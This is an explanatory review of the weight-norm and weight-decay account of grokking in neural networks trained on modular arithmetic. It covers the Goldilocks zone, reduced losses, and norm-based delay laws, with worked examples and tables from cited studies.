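# Weight Norm and Initialization Scale as an Explanation of Grokking

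## What grokking is and what the weight norm measures

Grokking is a delay between memorization and generalization in the training of a neural network. The network first memorizes its training data, meaning that it answers every training example correctly but still fails on unseen ones. After thousands more training steps that seem to change nothing, it begins, often quite suddenly, to generalize, meaning that it answers unseen examples correctly as well.

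One family of explanations attributes the delay to the size of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. On this view, a network with large weights can memorize its training data, but it generalizes only after weight decay has slowly shrunk those weights. Most of the evidence for and against comes from small networks that learn arithmetic.

### Addition modulo a prime

The usual task is addition modulo a prime number p, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 113, the sum of 50 and 100 is 37. There are p² ordered pairs, or 12,769 in this case. The experimenter picks a fraction of the pairs at random for training and uses the rest for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 51 comes after 50, and it chooses one of p possible answers. With p = 113,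 random guessing is right less than 1% of the time.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of this table. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and memorization was over by about step 1,400. Test accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues analyzed the network's internals and found that it adds by rotating points around circles, and that this mechanism was forming well before test accuracy rose. The sum of the squared weights also fell while test accuracy was low, and it fell faster once the test loss began to drop. When they supplied enough training data, the delay between memorization and the rise in test accuracy disappeared.

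Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered and named the effect in *Grokking*, using tables for addition, division and other operations. In their main example, division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, the network reached near-perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps but matched it on the held-out half only near step 1,000,000. This run used no weight decay, which is in tension with the results of Nanda and colleagues, whose networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularization (any technique that discourages overfitting).

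The grokking delay is the difference between the memorization time, the first step at which training accuracy passes some value near 100%, and the grokking time, the first step at which test accuracy passes a stated value. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses 99% for training and 90% for testing, while *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) uses 99% for both. In Manir and Rupa's reference run, on addition modulo 97 with 20% of the pairs for training, the memorization time was 1,000 steps and the grokking time was 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps.

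Their run also shows that test accuracy can plateau above chance. It stayed at about 19.9%, which Manir and Rupa describe as near chance, though chance for 97 possible answers is about 1%. This is probably because their network first adds its internal codes for the two numbers, so it gives the same answer to 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. About a fifth of the test pairs are training pairs in reverse order, and the network can get those right by memorization alone.

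### Logits, softmax and the two losses

For each input, the network outputs p numbers called logits, one per possible answer. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so the largest logit gets the highest probability. Training minimizes a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct answer, so it approaches 0 as that probability approaches 1. Squared-error loss doesn't use the softmax. It is the squared distance between the network's outputs and a target, usually 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all the others.

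Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while both losses depend on the logits' actual values. Much of the argument about grokking relies on this difference.

### Weight norm and initialization scale

The weight norm, w, is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. A network with two weights, 3 and 4, has norm 5. The norm is the distance from zero to the point whose coordinates are the weights, regardless of the direction in which that point lies.

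Studies differ in which weights they include in the sum. Truong and colleagues count the embedding (the learned list of numbers that stands for each symbol) and two other weight matrices, but leave out the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its result. For p = 59 they count about 88,000 weights, so a norm of 55, roughly what they record when the network generalizes, means a typical weight of 0.19. Manir and Rupa instead take the root-mean-square over all parameters, which divides out the number of weights, and most of their networks generalize at about 0.02. A norm and a root-mean-square are not comparable. Nanda and colleagues plot the squared norm.

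Software libraries draw a network's starting weights at random, at a size that standard recipes prescribe so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much as they pass through the layers. The initialization scale, α, multiplies every starting weight. At α = 1 the weights have their usual size, and α = 2 doubles every weight and therefore the norm. The usual size depends on the study. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which made the weight-norm explanation prominent, starts from the default of PyTorch, a widely used software library. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the He initialization, a recipe made for the kind of network used in that study.

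### Learning rate and weight decay

Training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, the optimizer computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move. Adam, a popular optimizer, also rescales each weight's move according to the size of that weight's past gradients.

Weight decay is a second force on the weights, and the data have no part in it: each step shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion. The older way to get this shrinkage was to add a penalty, λ/2 times the squared norm, to the loss. For plain gradient descent the two come to the same thing, up to a rescaling of λ. Under Adam they do not, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out, because Adam's rescaling also acts on the penalty, and weights with a history of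 large gradients then shrink less than the others. Their optimizer, AdamW, keeps the shrinkage apart from the gradient:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × (Adam's rescaled gradient)

The factor of η in front of λ comes from PyTorch's *AdamW*; Loshchilov and Hutter's own version shrinks the weights by λ directly. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the settings in Nanda and colleagues' run and in most of Power and colleagues' runs, weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at each step. Alone, it would halve the norm about every 700 steps, or about every 69,000 steps at PyTorch's default of λ = 0.01. In practice, the gradient counteracts the decay long before the weights vanish, because a network with tiny weights can no longer fit its training data.

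Values of λ do not carry over from one optimizer to another. Of the settings Manir and Rupa tried, λ = 0.001 gave the shortest delay for simple layered networks trained by gradient descent with momentum, and λ = 5 gave the shortest delay for transformers trained with AdamW.

### What happens when every weight grows

Large weights matter because they change the network's output, and for one common kind of network an exact rule describes how.

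In a ReLU network with L layers, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and between layers the ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number c also multiplies its output by c. If we ignore biases, multiplying every weight by c therefore adds one factor of c at each layer, which multiplies the network's output by c^L. Lyu and colleagues write this rule as f(cθ; x) = c^L f(θ; x), where θ stands for all the weights and x for the input.

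Suppose a two-layer network has to choose among three answers and, for some input, produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Scaling its weights by α multiplies the logits by α²:

| α | Logits | Probability of first answer | Cross-entropy if the first answer is correct | Cross-entropy if the second answer is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
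| 2 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| 3 | 18, 9, 0 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 9.00 |

The first answer has the highest probability in every row, so accuracy never changes, but the loss changes a great deal. On an example that the network gets right, larger weights alone bring the cross-entropy almost to zero. The gradient shrinks too, because its size on the correct logit is one minus the probability of the correct answer, which is 0.33 at α = 1 and about 0.0001 at α = 3. On an example that the network gets wrong, the same growth in the weights increases the loss. A memorizing network gets many training examples right and many test examples wrong.

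Under squared error, by contrast, the target fixes the size of the output. If a network's outputs of 1, 0 and 0 match its target exactly, doubling the weights changes them to 4, 0 and 0, with a squared error of 9. Truong (2026) bases an experiment on this difference in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* He measures the logit scale, the typical size of the logits, as the average length of the logit vector over all p² pairs. He finds that it stays close to a fixed value under squared error but can move freely under cross-entropy.

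The rule also implies that any classification a ReLU network can produce at one weight norm, it can produce at every other norm by scaling its weights. Lyu and colleagues observe that small weights therefore cannot help these networks generalize by restricting them to simple functions. If the norm matters for such networks, it must matter during training, by affecting which solutions the optimizer reaches and how fast.

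The rule holds only partly for many real networks. Biases in the later layers break it, and so does attention in transformers, which applies a softmax inside the network. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside most transformers to a standard size, breaks it more thoroughly because, as Truong and colleagues point out, the weights before it can grow or shrink with little effect on the output. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer without layer normalization.

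### What moves the weights after memorization

Once a network has memorized its training set, its training loss and the gradient of that loss are both close to zero. An optimizer that followed only this gradient would leave the weights roughly where they were. Yet over the next several thousand steps the weights move to a quite different solution that works on pairs the network never saw in training. An explanation of grokking has to account for this movement.

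Weight decay is the obvious candidate to explain grokking, since it keeps shrinking the weights regardless of the loss. When Liu and colleagues repeated Nanda and colleagues' set-up, the weight norm changed as expected if weight decay is responsible. It rose while the network memorized, peaked during the flat stretch, and fell below its starting value as the network generalized.

The weight-norm explanation of grokking makes three claims. First, a large weight norm causes memorization, because large-norm networks can fit the training data in many ways, most of which don't generalize. Second, weight decay sets the length of the delay before generalization, because it reduces the norm once the gradient has faded, and weaker decay takes longer to do this. Third, the network generalizes when its norm reaches a particular value.

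## The range of weight norms where networks are said to generalize

A network's weight norm is the distance of its weights from zero, so all settings of the weights with the same norm lie on a sphere. Liu and colleagues claim that the solutions that generalize lie in a shell around one such sphere. They call this shell the Goldilocks zone because the weights there are neither too small nor too large. *The Goldilocks Zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2018), from which they took the name, used it for a region where the loss curves upward in almost every direction.

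### A shell of high curvature

Fort and Scherlis studied networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or small color photographs (CIFAR-10). Most were fully connected networks of various widths and depths, with either ReLU or tanh activations (tanh is an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1). They also tried convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image.

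Such networks can have hundreds of thousands of weights, too many to measure the curvature of the loss in every direction. Fort and Scherlis therefore picked a random starting point at distance r from zero, drew a small number d of random directions through it, and let the optimizer move only along those. In other runs they confined the optimizer to a low-dimensional sphere of radius r, so that the norm couldn't change.

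With so few dimensions, they could compute the Hessian, H, a d × d table of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues, h₁ to h_d, are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. A positive eigenvalue means that the loss curves up like a valley in that direction, and a negative one that it curves down like a hill. Fort and Scherlis recorded the share of eigenvalues that were positive, and also the ratio

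Tr(H)/‖H‖ = (h₁ + … + h_d) / √(h₁² + … + h_d²)

The top of this fraction reflects the average curvature, and the bottom reflects how much the curvature varies. They show that in a space with D dimensions, the curvature in a random direction averages Tr(H)/D with a standard deviation of √2‖H‖/D. So if the ratio is much larger than 1, almost every random direction curves upward. At the usual starting radius their ratio was about 6, so the average was more than four standard deviations above zero.

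Both measures were unusually high within a band of radii, which Fort and Scherlis describe as a thick, hollow shell. The two most common initialization methods, Xavier and He, start networks inside this shell. They draw each weight at random with standard deviation σ, and the norm of N such weights is nearly always close to σ√N, so every network starts at nearly the same distance from zero. For fully connected networks, the ratio peaked at that distance.

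The radius also affected training. Networks restricted to spheres reached good accuracy only near the Xavier radius. Networks restricted to planes also did well at small radii and failed only at large ones. Fort and Scherlis's explanation is that a flat plane close to zero still extends outward into the shell, while a small sphere never reaches it.

Fort and Scherlis explain the shell's inner edge by how the loss of a random network depends on its weight norm r. When the weights are tiny, the logits are nearly equal and the loss stays at about log 10 ≈ 2.3 for ten classes. Beyond a certain norm, the loss of a ReLU network with L layers grows like r^L. A line tangent to a sphere centered at zero moves away from zero in both directions, so where the loss rises with the norm, it curves upward along tangent lines at every point on the sphere. The outer edge appears where the hills and valleys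 of the loss along the sphere itself become sharper, but Fort and Scherlis do not explain why this happens.

Fort and Scherlis did not claim that the shell separates networks that generalize from networks that only memorize. They report accuracy on held-out images without the training accuracy, so a low figure may mean that the network failed to learn anything. Within the shell, the curvature ratio was uncorrelated with accuracy, and they concluded that it marks good places to start training rather than good places to finish. However, they conjectured that the shell also contains many good final points, partly because networks that started closer to zero moved out to it during ordinary training.

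### The reduced loss

Liu and colleagues cite Fort and Scherlis for the claim that networks generalize better inside a shell in weight space than outside it. That claim goes beyond what Fort and Scherlis measured, so the evidence for it has to come from Liu and colleagues' own experiments.

Their main tool is the reduced loss, which turns a landscape with thousands of dimensions into a curve against the norm. Let θ stand for all the weights and w for a chosen norm. Among all settings with that norm, they look for the one with the lowest training loss:

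θ*(w) = the θ with ‖θ‖ = w that minimizes the training loss

reduced training loss at w = training loss of θ*(w)

reduced test loss at w = test loss of θ*(w)

The reduced test loss is the test loss at θ*(w), the weights of norm w that fit the training data best. The test data are not used to choose these weights.

To find θ*(w), Liu and colleagues train the network as usual but rescale its weights to norm w after every step. Suppose w is 5 and the weights are 3 and 4. If a step moves them to 3 and 4.5, the norm rises to 5.41, and multiplying both weights by 5/5.41 gives 2.77 and 4.16, which brings the norm back to 5. The researchers train until the loss stops improving, treat the result as the true minimum for that norm, and repeat this for other norms.

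### The L and the U

*Omnigrok* claims that, plotted against weight norm, the reduced training loss is L-shaped and the reduced test loss is U-shaped, which it calls the LU mechanism. Below a critical norm, w_c, the network can't fit even its training data, so both losses are high. Above w_c, the training loss stays near zero while the test loss rises, because the network can fit the training data in many ways that don't generalize. Weight decay adds a term proportional to the squared norm, so the flat part of the L slopes down toward smaller norms.

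A tiny example shows both shapes. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) includes a linear model that learns to add three numbers by multiplying each by its own weight and summing the results. The correct weights are 1, 1 and 1. Suppose that the only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and that the loss is the squared error. Any three weights that sum to 3 then fit it perfectly. If the test inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the test loss is the squared distance between the weights and (1, 1, 1). The reduced losses follow by algebra:

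| Norm w | Reduced training loss | Reduced test loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |

The critical norm is √3 ≈ 1.73, the length of the correct weights. At norm 3 the model can have the weights (3, 0, 0) or (−1, 2, 2), both of which memorize the example but get most other sums wrong.

Liu and colleagues argue that the reduced training loss should never rise with the norm, because one can always increase the norm by adding non-zero weights that don't affect the network's output. This requires spare weights, which the three-weight model has only when it is trained on one or two independent examples. With three, only (1, 1, 1) fits, and the training loss becomes U-shaped too.

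A ReLU network's weight norm can always increase without changing the network's output. For example, if a hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, changing them to 10 and 0.1 raises the norm of the pair from 1.4 to 10. The output stays the same because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. The true reduced training loss of a ReLU network therefore cannot rise as the weight norm increases.

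Liu and colleagues computed reduced losses for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, and found that the LU shape held from α = 0.1 to α = 4. Above 4 the training loss rose, which they suggested might be due to problems with the optimizer. If so, the optimizer was no longer finding the minimum training loss at those norms, and the test losses there were measured at whatever point it reached instead.

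### A student that imitates a teacher

Liu and colleagues' clearest landscape comes from a toy problem in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. Both networks take 5 numbers as input, pass them through two tanh layers of 100 units each, and output 5 numbers. The teacher keeps its random starting weights at the standard scale, α = 1, and the student starts from different random weights. The student trains on 100 random inputs labeled with the teacher's outputs and is tested on another 100.

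The student has about 11,000 weights and biases and only 500 numbers to fit, so it's unsurprising that it can memorize them. The reduced training loss fell as α rose to 1 and stayed near zero at larger α. The reduced test loss was lowest at α ≈ 1. When Liu and colleagues trained students without fixing the norm, those that started at α = 2 needed weight decay to generalize and those that started at α = 0.5 did not, as expected from the two loss curves.

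The setup partly determines where the minimum falls. The teacher is itself a perfect solution, with zero training loss and zero test loss, and its norm is almost exactly that of a student at α = 1, because random weights initialized the same way nearly always have about the same norm. At least one generalizing solution therefore exists at α = 1 before any training. A more informative test would be to double the teacher's weights and check whether the student's minimum moves to α = 2. If it does, the critical norm reflects the size of the rule the student has to learn rather than anything special about the standard initialization.

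### More training data

The landscape changes with the number of training examples because each example rules out some ways of memorizing. In the transformer experiment, Liu and colleagues varied both the norm and the share of the addition table used for training. When that share was below about 25%, the network did not generalize at any norm. On MNIST, training on more images widened the range of norms with low test error, so a large initial norm did less harm.

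The mismatch between the two curves can disappear with enough data. Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on film reviews and molecules, and the training and test losses had similar U shapes on the full set of reviews and on the larger samples of molecules. In that case a network can't have low training loss and high test loss at the same time, so the LU mechanism predicts no grokking. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the delay disappears when the training set is large enough.

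### How far the U-shape supports the explanation

Liu and colleagues call the U-shape "empirically common rather than provably universal". Some of the U-shape's limits follow from how the reduced loss is defined.

When the training loss is zero across a whole region, many weight settings tie for the minimum at each norm. The formula doesn't specify which one to use, so the result depends on the optimizer and its starting point. In a ReLU network, any solution that generalizes at norm w_c also has exact copies at every larger norm, by the same rebalancing of incoming and outgoing weights. The right-hand side of the U therefore shows, at most, that the optimizer rarely finds generalizing solutions at large norms, even though they exist there. The U is still a reasonable basis for an explanation of grokking, but it depends partly on how the network is trained.

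The U shape also depends on the correct weights having a small norm. Suppose the three-weight model had to learn the weights (2, 1, 0). The example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 fits this rule too, and the solution with the smallest norm is still (1, 1, 1), which now has a test loss of 2. The correct weights have a larger norm, √5 ≈ 2.24, so shrinking the weights to the smallest norm that fits the data would take the model past the correct solution. Even at a norm of √5, the weights (0, 1, 2) fit the training example equally well and have a test loss of 8, so the reduced test loss could be anything from 0 to 8 depending on where the optimizer ended up.

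The reduced loss also reveals little about the path a network takes, because it gives one point per norm and a network in ordinary training may pass through quite different points. *The Geometry of Grokking* proposes that once a network has memorized its data, weight decay reduces its norm along the steepest path that keeps the training loss at zero. In four runs of the three-weight model from different starting points, the weights first moved to the plane of perfect fits and then went straight to the solution with the smallest norm. Their direction had to change along with their length, since shrinking (3, 0, 0) cannot produce (1, 1, 1). In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), by contrast, networks that learned modular addition and subtraction without weight decay grokked while their norms rose throughout training.

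### Later studies of the curvature zone

Later work on Fort and Scherlis's shell suggests that the weight norm matters there because of how it affects the logits. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent Properties of the Local Geometry of Neural Loss Landscapes*, described the shell as a range of initial weight variances associated with successful training. They modeled the curvature of the loss using the softmax's class probabilities.

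Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, then showed that the norm alone doesn't define the zone. They considered networks that obey the α^L scaling rule, such as ReLU networks without biases, and divided every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. Setting T = α^L cancels the effect of the larger weights. The two-layer network whose logits grew from 2, 1 and 0 to 18, 9 and 0 at α = 3 gets its old logits back at T = 9. The curvature ratio also returns to its old value, so a network of any norm can lie inside the zone if the temperature is set to match. With a learning rate α² times as large, the scaled network follows the same training path as the original.

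The critical norm in grokking is therefore not a property of the weights alone. Suppose a ReLU network without biases groks under plain gradient descent with cross-entropy loss and weight decay. If its initial weights are doubled, its logits divided by 2^L, the learning rate multiplied by four and the weight decay divided by four, its weights stay exactly twice as large throughout training, so it groks at the same step but at twice the norm. A critical norm can still be stable within one set-up, as it was for Manir and Rupa, whose five networks of the same width generalized at norms that varied by about 15%.

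Vysogorets and colleagues also explained both edges of the zone. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss has one part that comes from the softmax, which supplies the excess positive curvature, and another that comes from how the logits curve as the weights change. When the weights are large, the softmax gives nearly all the probability to one answer for every training example, and its part of the curvature vanishes. When the weights are small, both parts shrink, but the softmax part shrinks faster, by an extra factor of α^L.

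They then trained scaled networks with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, to check whether the zone predicts success. It did so poorly:

- A fully connected network on images of clothing, started far outside the zone at α = 1,000, reached zero training error. Its test accuracy stopped at 75%, which was 10% below the unscaled network's.
- A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 never did better than chance at any α above 1.8, whatever the learning rate, though its zone ran from α = 1 to α = 18.
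- Networks that started with very small weights grew until they reached the zone and then trained normally, provided the learning rate was not too high.

The clothing result supports Liu and colleagues because it shows a large-norm network that fits its training data but does worse on the test data. It also shows that a network can fit the data without high initial curvature, and the convolutional network shows that high initial curvature does not guarantee a fit.

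In the most recent measurement, *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) trained small tanh networks to solve a differential equation. Such a network has no labeled data, and its loss measures how badly its output violates the equation. They held the weight norm fixed at each of ten values by rescaling after every step, as Liu and colleagues do, with five runs per value. They compared two losses for the same equation, the squared error in the equation itself and an energy that the correct solution minimizes, a method known as Deep Ritz.

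Both losses failed at small radii. The squared-error loss was lowest between radius 10 and radius 30 and rose steadily beyond that, so its zone had two edges. The energy loss did about equally well at every radius from 10 upward, so its zone had no outer edge within the range tested. The outer edge therefore depended on the loss, even with the same network and equation. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard report the training loss after 5,000 steps and no test error, so their zone, like Fort and Scherlis's, concerns whether a network trains. The rise in squared-error loss at large radii is also hard to reconcile with an L-shaped training loss, unless the optimizer needed more steps there.

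Without the constraint, networks that started with small weights grew to a norm of about 10, close to the norm PyTorch's default initialization gives. In a harder problem, the deformation of an elastic solid, 16 of 20 runs ended near the same norm, and the other four were the only ones that failed to reach a low loss.

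## How weight decay sets the length of the delay

If generalizing solutions have a smaller weight norm than memorizing ones, the delay should be the time weight decay takes to shrink the network's norm from the larger value to the smaller. Liu and colleagues expressed this as a formula, which makes it the easiest part of the weight-norm explanation to test.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose that a network has memorized its training data and that its norm is above the critical norm, w_c. The gradient of the training loss is close to zero, so only weight decay still moves the weights. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, and therefore multiplies the norm by the same factor. The norm shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size:

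dw/dt = −ηλw

Here t counts training steps. Starting from a norm of w₀, the norm decays exponentially:

w(t) = w₀e^(−ηλt)

It reaches w_c when e^(−ηλt) = w_c/w₀. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives the delay:

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

For example, if a network starts at three times the critical norm and trains with η = 0.001, the delay is about 11,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and about 1,100 steps at λ = 1, since ln 3 is about 1.1. At λ = 0 the norm never falls and the network never generalizes. The starting norm matters less than the weight decay because the delay depends on it only logarithmically. Starting at nine times the critical norm instead of three only doubles the delay.

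Liu and colleagues first give the formula as ln(w₀/w_c)/λ, without η, and include η in a later equation. The first version is correct if time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, as in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026). If time is counted in steps, it gives 1.1 steps for the example at λ = 1, which is a thousand times too short.

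They also use the norm at initialization for w₀. This works for a network that starts with very large weights and memorizes quickly. On modular addition, the norm rises while the network memorizes, so the norm at the end of memorization is a better value for w₀.

The assumption that the gradient is zero can't be exactly right. Weight decay alone would only scale the weights down, which doesn't change the answers of a ReLU network without biases. The gradient must therefore change the direction of the weights, and it becomes nonzero again whenever the shrinkage starts to raise the training loss. The formula can give the time that weight decay needs, but it leaves out how the network reaches a generalizing solution.

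### Tests of the 1/λ relation

Liu and colleagues first tested the formula on their teacher-student problem. They did six training runs, one for each combination of initialization scale (α = 0.5 or 2) and weight decay (λ = 0, 0.03 or 1). The students output numbers instead of choosing among answers, so an example counted as correct if its error was below 0.01.

Weight decay made a difference only for the students that started at α = 2. With λ = 0.03, the student generalized long after it had fitted its training data. With λ = 1 it generalized sooner, and without weight decay it never did.

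They then trained more students from α = 2 with values of λ between 0.03 and 1. The number of steps to 95% training accuracy didn't depend on λ, while the number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. The critical norm of these students is at about α = 1, so the formula gives a delay of ln 2/(ηλ). At the learning rate of 0.0003, this is about 77,000 steps for λ = 0.03 and 2,300 steps for λ = 1. The runs lasted 100,000 steps, which would be too few for a much weaker weight decay to bring the weights down to the critical norm.

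In modular addition experiments using Nanda and colleagues' set-up, the time to reach a given test accuracy was proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay, over about two orders of magnitude. Some random initializations consistently took longer than others, but the relation fitted each one well. On handwritten digits, it held only for λ between about 0.1 and 1.

The relation is older than the study of grokking. As Liu and colleagues point out, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari reported in *On the Training Dynamics of Deep Networks with L₂ Regularization* (2020) that the number of steps to the best test performance is inversely proportional to λ.

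These results are good evidence that weight decay sets the length of the delay, but much weaker evidence that a network generalizes when it reaches a particular norm. Once the training gradient has nearly vanished, weight decay drives the remaining changes in the weights, so almost any change will happen about ten times as fast if λ is ten times as large. In Liu and colleagues' more detailed model of addition, for example, the norm first shrinks, and then the network drifts along the edge of the low-loss region until it generalizes, but the total delay is still inversely proportional to ηλ. Testing the rest of the formula requires measuring the norms.

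### The norm-separation law

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, measured them. They work with the squared norm, V. V_mem is its value when training accuracy reaches 99%, and V_post is its value after the network has generalized. Each step of pure weight decay multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², which is about 1 − 2ηλ, so the delay is

grokking time − memorization time ≈ ln(V_mem/V_post) / (2ηλ)

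This is the earlier formula again, because ln V is twice ln w.

The norm-separation paper's main statement of the law uses ηλ instead of the 2ηλ used here. Both are consistent with its theorem, which fixes the delay only up to a constant factor. But the factor of 2 matters when comparing the measurements with weight decay alone. In ten runs with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the squared norm V fell toward its final level by about 0.14% of the remaining gap per step. Truong and colleagues describe this as 41% faster than weight decay alone, which shrinks the norm by 0.1% per step. But weight decay alone shrinks the squared norm by 0.2% per step, so V actually fell about 30% more slowly.

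Their main experiment trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using half the table, with AdamW at η = 0.001. They did ten runs for each of eight values of λ:

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking time (steps) | V_mem | V_post (or V at the end) | Delay × λ / ln(V_mem/V_post) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – |
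| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 447 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 434 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 | – |

If the law held exactly, the last column would be 1/(2η) = 500 in every row. The measured values run from 625 down to 434, so the law is accurate to within 25% over a tenfold range of λ, which is good for a formula with no fitted constant.

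The last column falls as λ rises, so the delay shrinks a little faster than 1/λ. Calculated from the table, the delay falls from about 12,100 steps at λ = 0.1 to about 990 at λ = 1, a factor of 12. The grokking time falls only sixfold because it includes the time to memorize, which is about half of it at λ = 1.

The prediction held less well for the learning rate. At λ = 1, Truong and colleagues lowered η from 0.002 to 0.0001, which should make the delay about 20 times as long. The mean grokking time rose from 840 steps to 100,350, about 120 times as long. They report an R² of 0.92 for a straight-line fit of these times against 1/η, but the line has a large negative intercept, so the times are not proportional to 1/η. They suggest that noise and a changing V_mem account for the difference. Noise is plausible, since they trained on batches of 512 examples, and in Luo and colleagues' theory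 the ratio of learning rate to batch size sets the amount of noise.

They also varied the modulus p from 53 to 127, with seven runs for each value. The mean delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585. V_mem fell and V_post rose as p increased, so the law also predicts a shorter delay, but its predictions fall only from 1,679 steps to 1,004. Across the 49 runs, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The law orders the runs well but understates how much their delays differ.

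### Is the final norm predicted?

Truong and colleagues treat V_mem and V_post as quantities to measure, and say that predicting them from the task is beyond the scope of their theory. V_mem can be measured as soon as the network has memorized, but V_post only after it has generalized, when the delay is already known.

This makes the agreement less impressive than it looks. If V decays exponentially at a known rate, the time from memorization to any later moment equals the logarithm of the ratio of V at memorization to V at that moment, divided by the rate. So if V_post is close to the value of V when the network generalizes, the law will fit even if the norm has nothing to do with generalization. The fit mainly confirms that the norm decays roughly exponentially after memorization.

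The table is also evidence against a single critical norm. For the same task and architecture, V_post falls from 1,942 at λ = 0.1 to 266 at λ = 1, which corresponds to norms of about 44 and 16. These are norms after generalization, so a fixed threshold could still exist above them, but V_post can't be that threshold.

To predict the delay, Truong and colleagues propose fitting an exponential curve to the norm over the first 100 steps after memorization and using the level at which the curve flattens out as an estimate of V_post. They tried this on 60 runs that differed only in their random seed. The average error was 34.6%, and 57 of the 60 predictions were too long. The delays themselves varied by only about 19%, so guessing the average delay would have done better. That guess would require earlier runs at the same settings, though, while the curve can be fitted from the current run alone.

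### Too little weight decay and too much

None of the networks with λ = 0.01 or below grokked before the runs stopped at 15,000 steps, and the law doesn't predict that they should have. At λ = 0.01, V would take about 100,000 steps to fall from 14,686 to 1,942, the value of V_post at λ = 0.1. In 15,000 steps it fell by 19%. Truong and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a gap between V_mem and V_post, but the runs ended too early to show whether there is one. At λ = 0.001 the squared norm rose slightly, probably because the remaining gradient of the cross-entropy loss was still pushing the logits up and outweighed the weak decay.

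Strong weight decay interferes with memorization itself. It acts from the first step, so it has already removed much of the norm by the time the network has memorized. In most of their runs at λ = 1, memorization took about 800 steps, long enough for decay alone to shrink V by a factor of about 5. The measured V_mem at λ = 1 is 5.6 times smaller than at λ = 0.001. In Luo and colleagues' theory, the squared norm at memorization also falls as λ rises, and it does so exponentially.

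At λ = 2, V_mem and V_post are both about 600. Truong and colleagues take the failure of seven of the ten runs to generalize as support for their theory, because there is no norm gap to close. But if the two norms are equal, the formula gives a delay of zero. The three runs that generalized took more than 40,000 steps on average, 20 times as long as at λ = 1. Something other than the time to shrink the norm must have caused that delay.

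At λ = 5 none of the runs generalized. Truong and colleagues attribute this to weight decay overwhelming the gradient from the start, so that the network never memorizes. They found that plain stochastic gradient descent failed in the same way at λ = 1 and η = 0.001, where the squared norm fell below 0.001 and the network never memorized. AdamW did not fail at the same settings because Adam's rescaling enlarges small gradients, which helps them counteract the decay.

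### A threshold fixed in advance

The same four authors dealt with the problem of the unknown final norm in a second paper. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, replace V_post with a threshold V⋆, the squared norm at which test accuracy rises. The delay is then a first-passage time, the time until a quantity first crosses a given level:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V⋆) / (2κηλ)

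The constant κ corrects for the norm shrinking more slowly under AdamW than under pure weight decay. Both constants, κ = 0.252 and V⋆ = 2,501, were estimated from runs at a single setting (addition modulo 97, η = 0.001, λ = 1). In that setting V_mem was about 11,900, so the predicted delay is about 3,100 steps.

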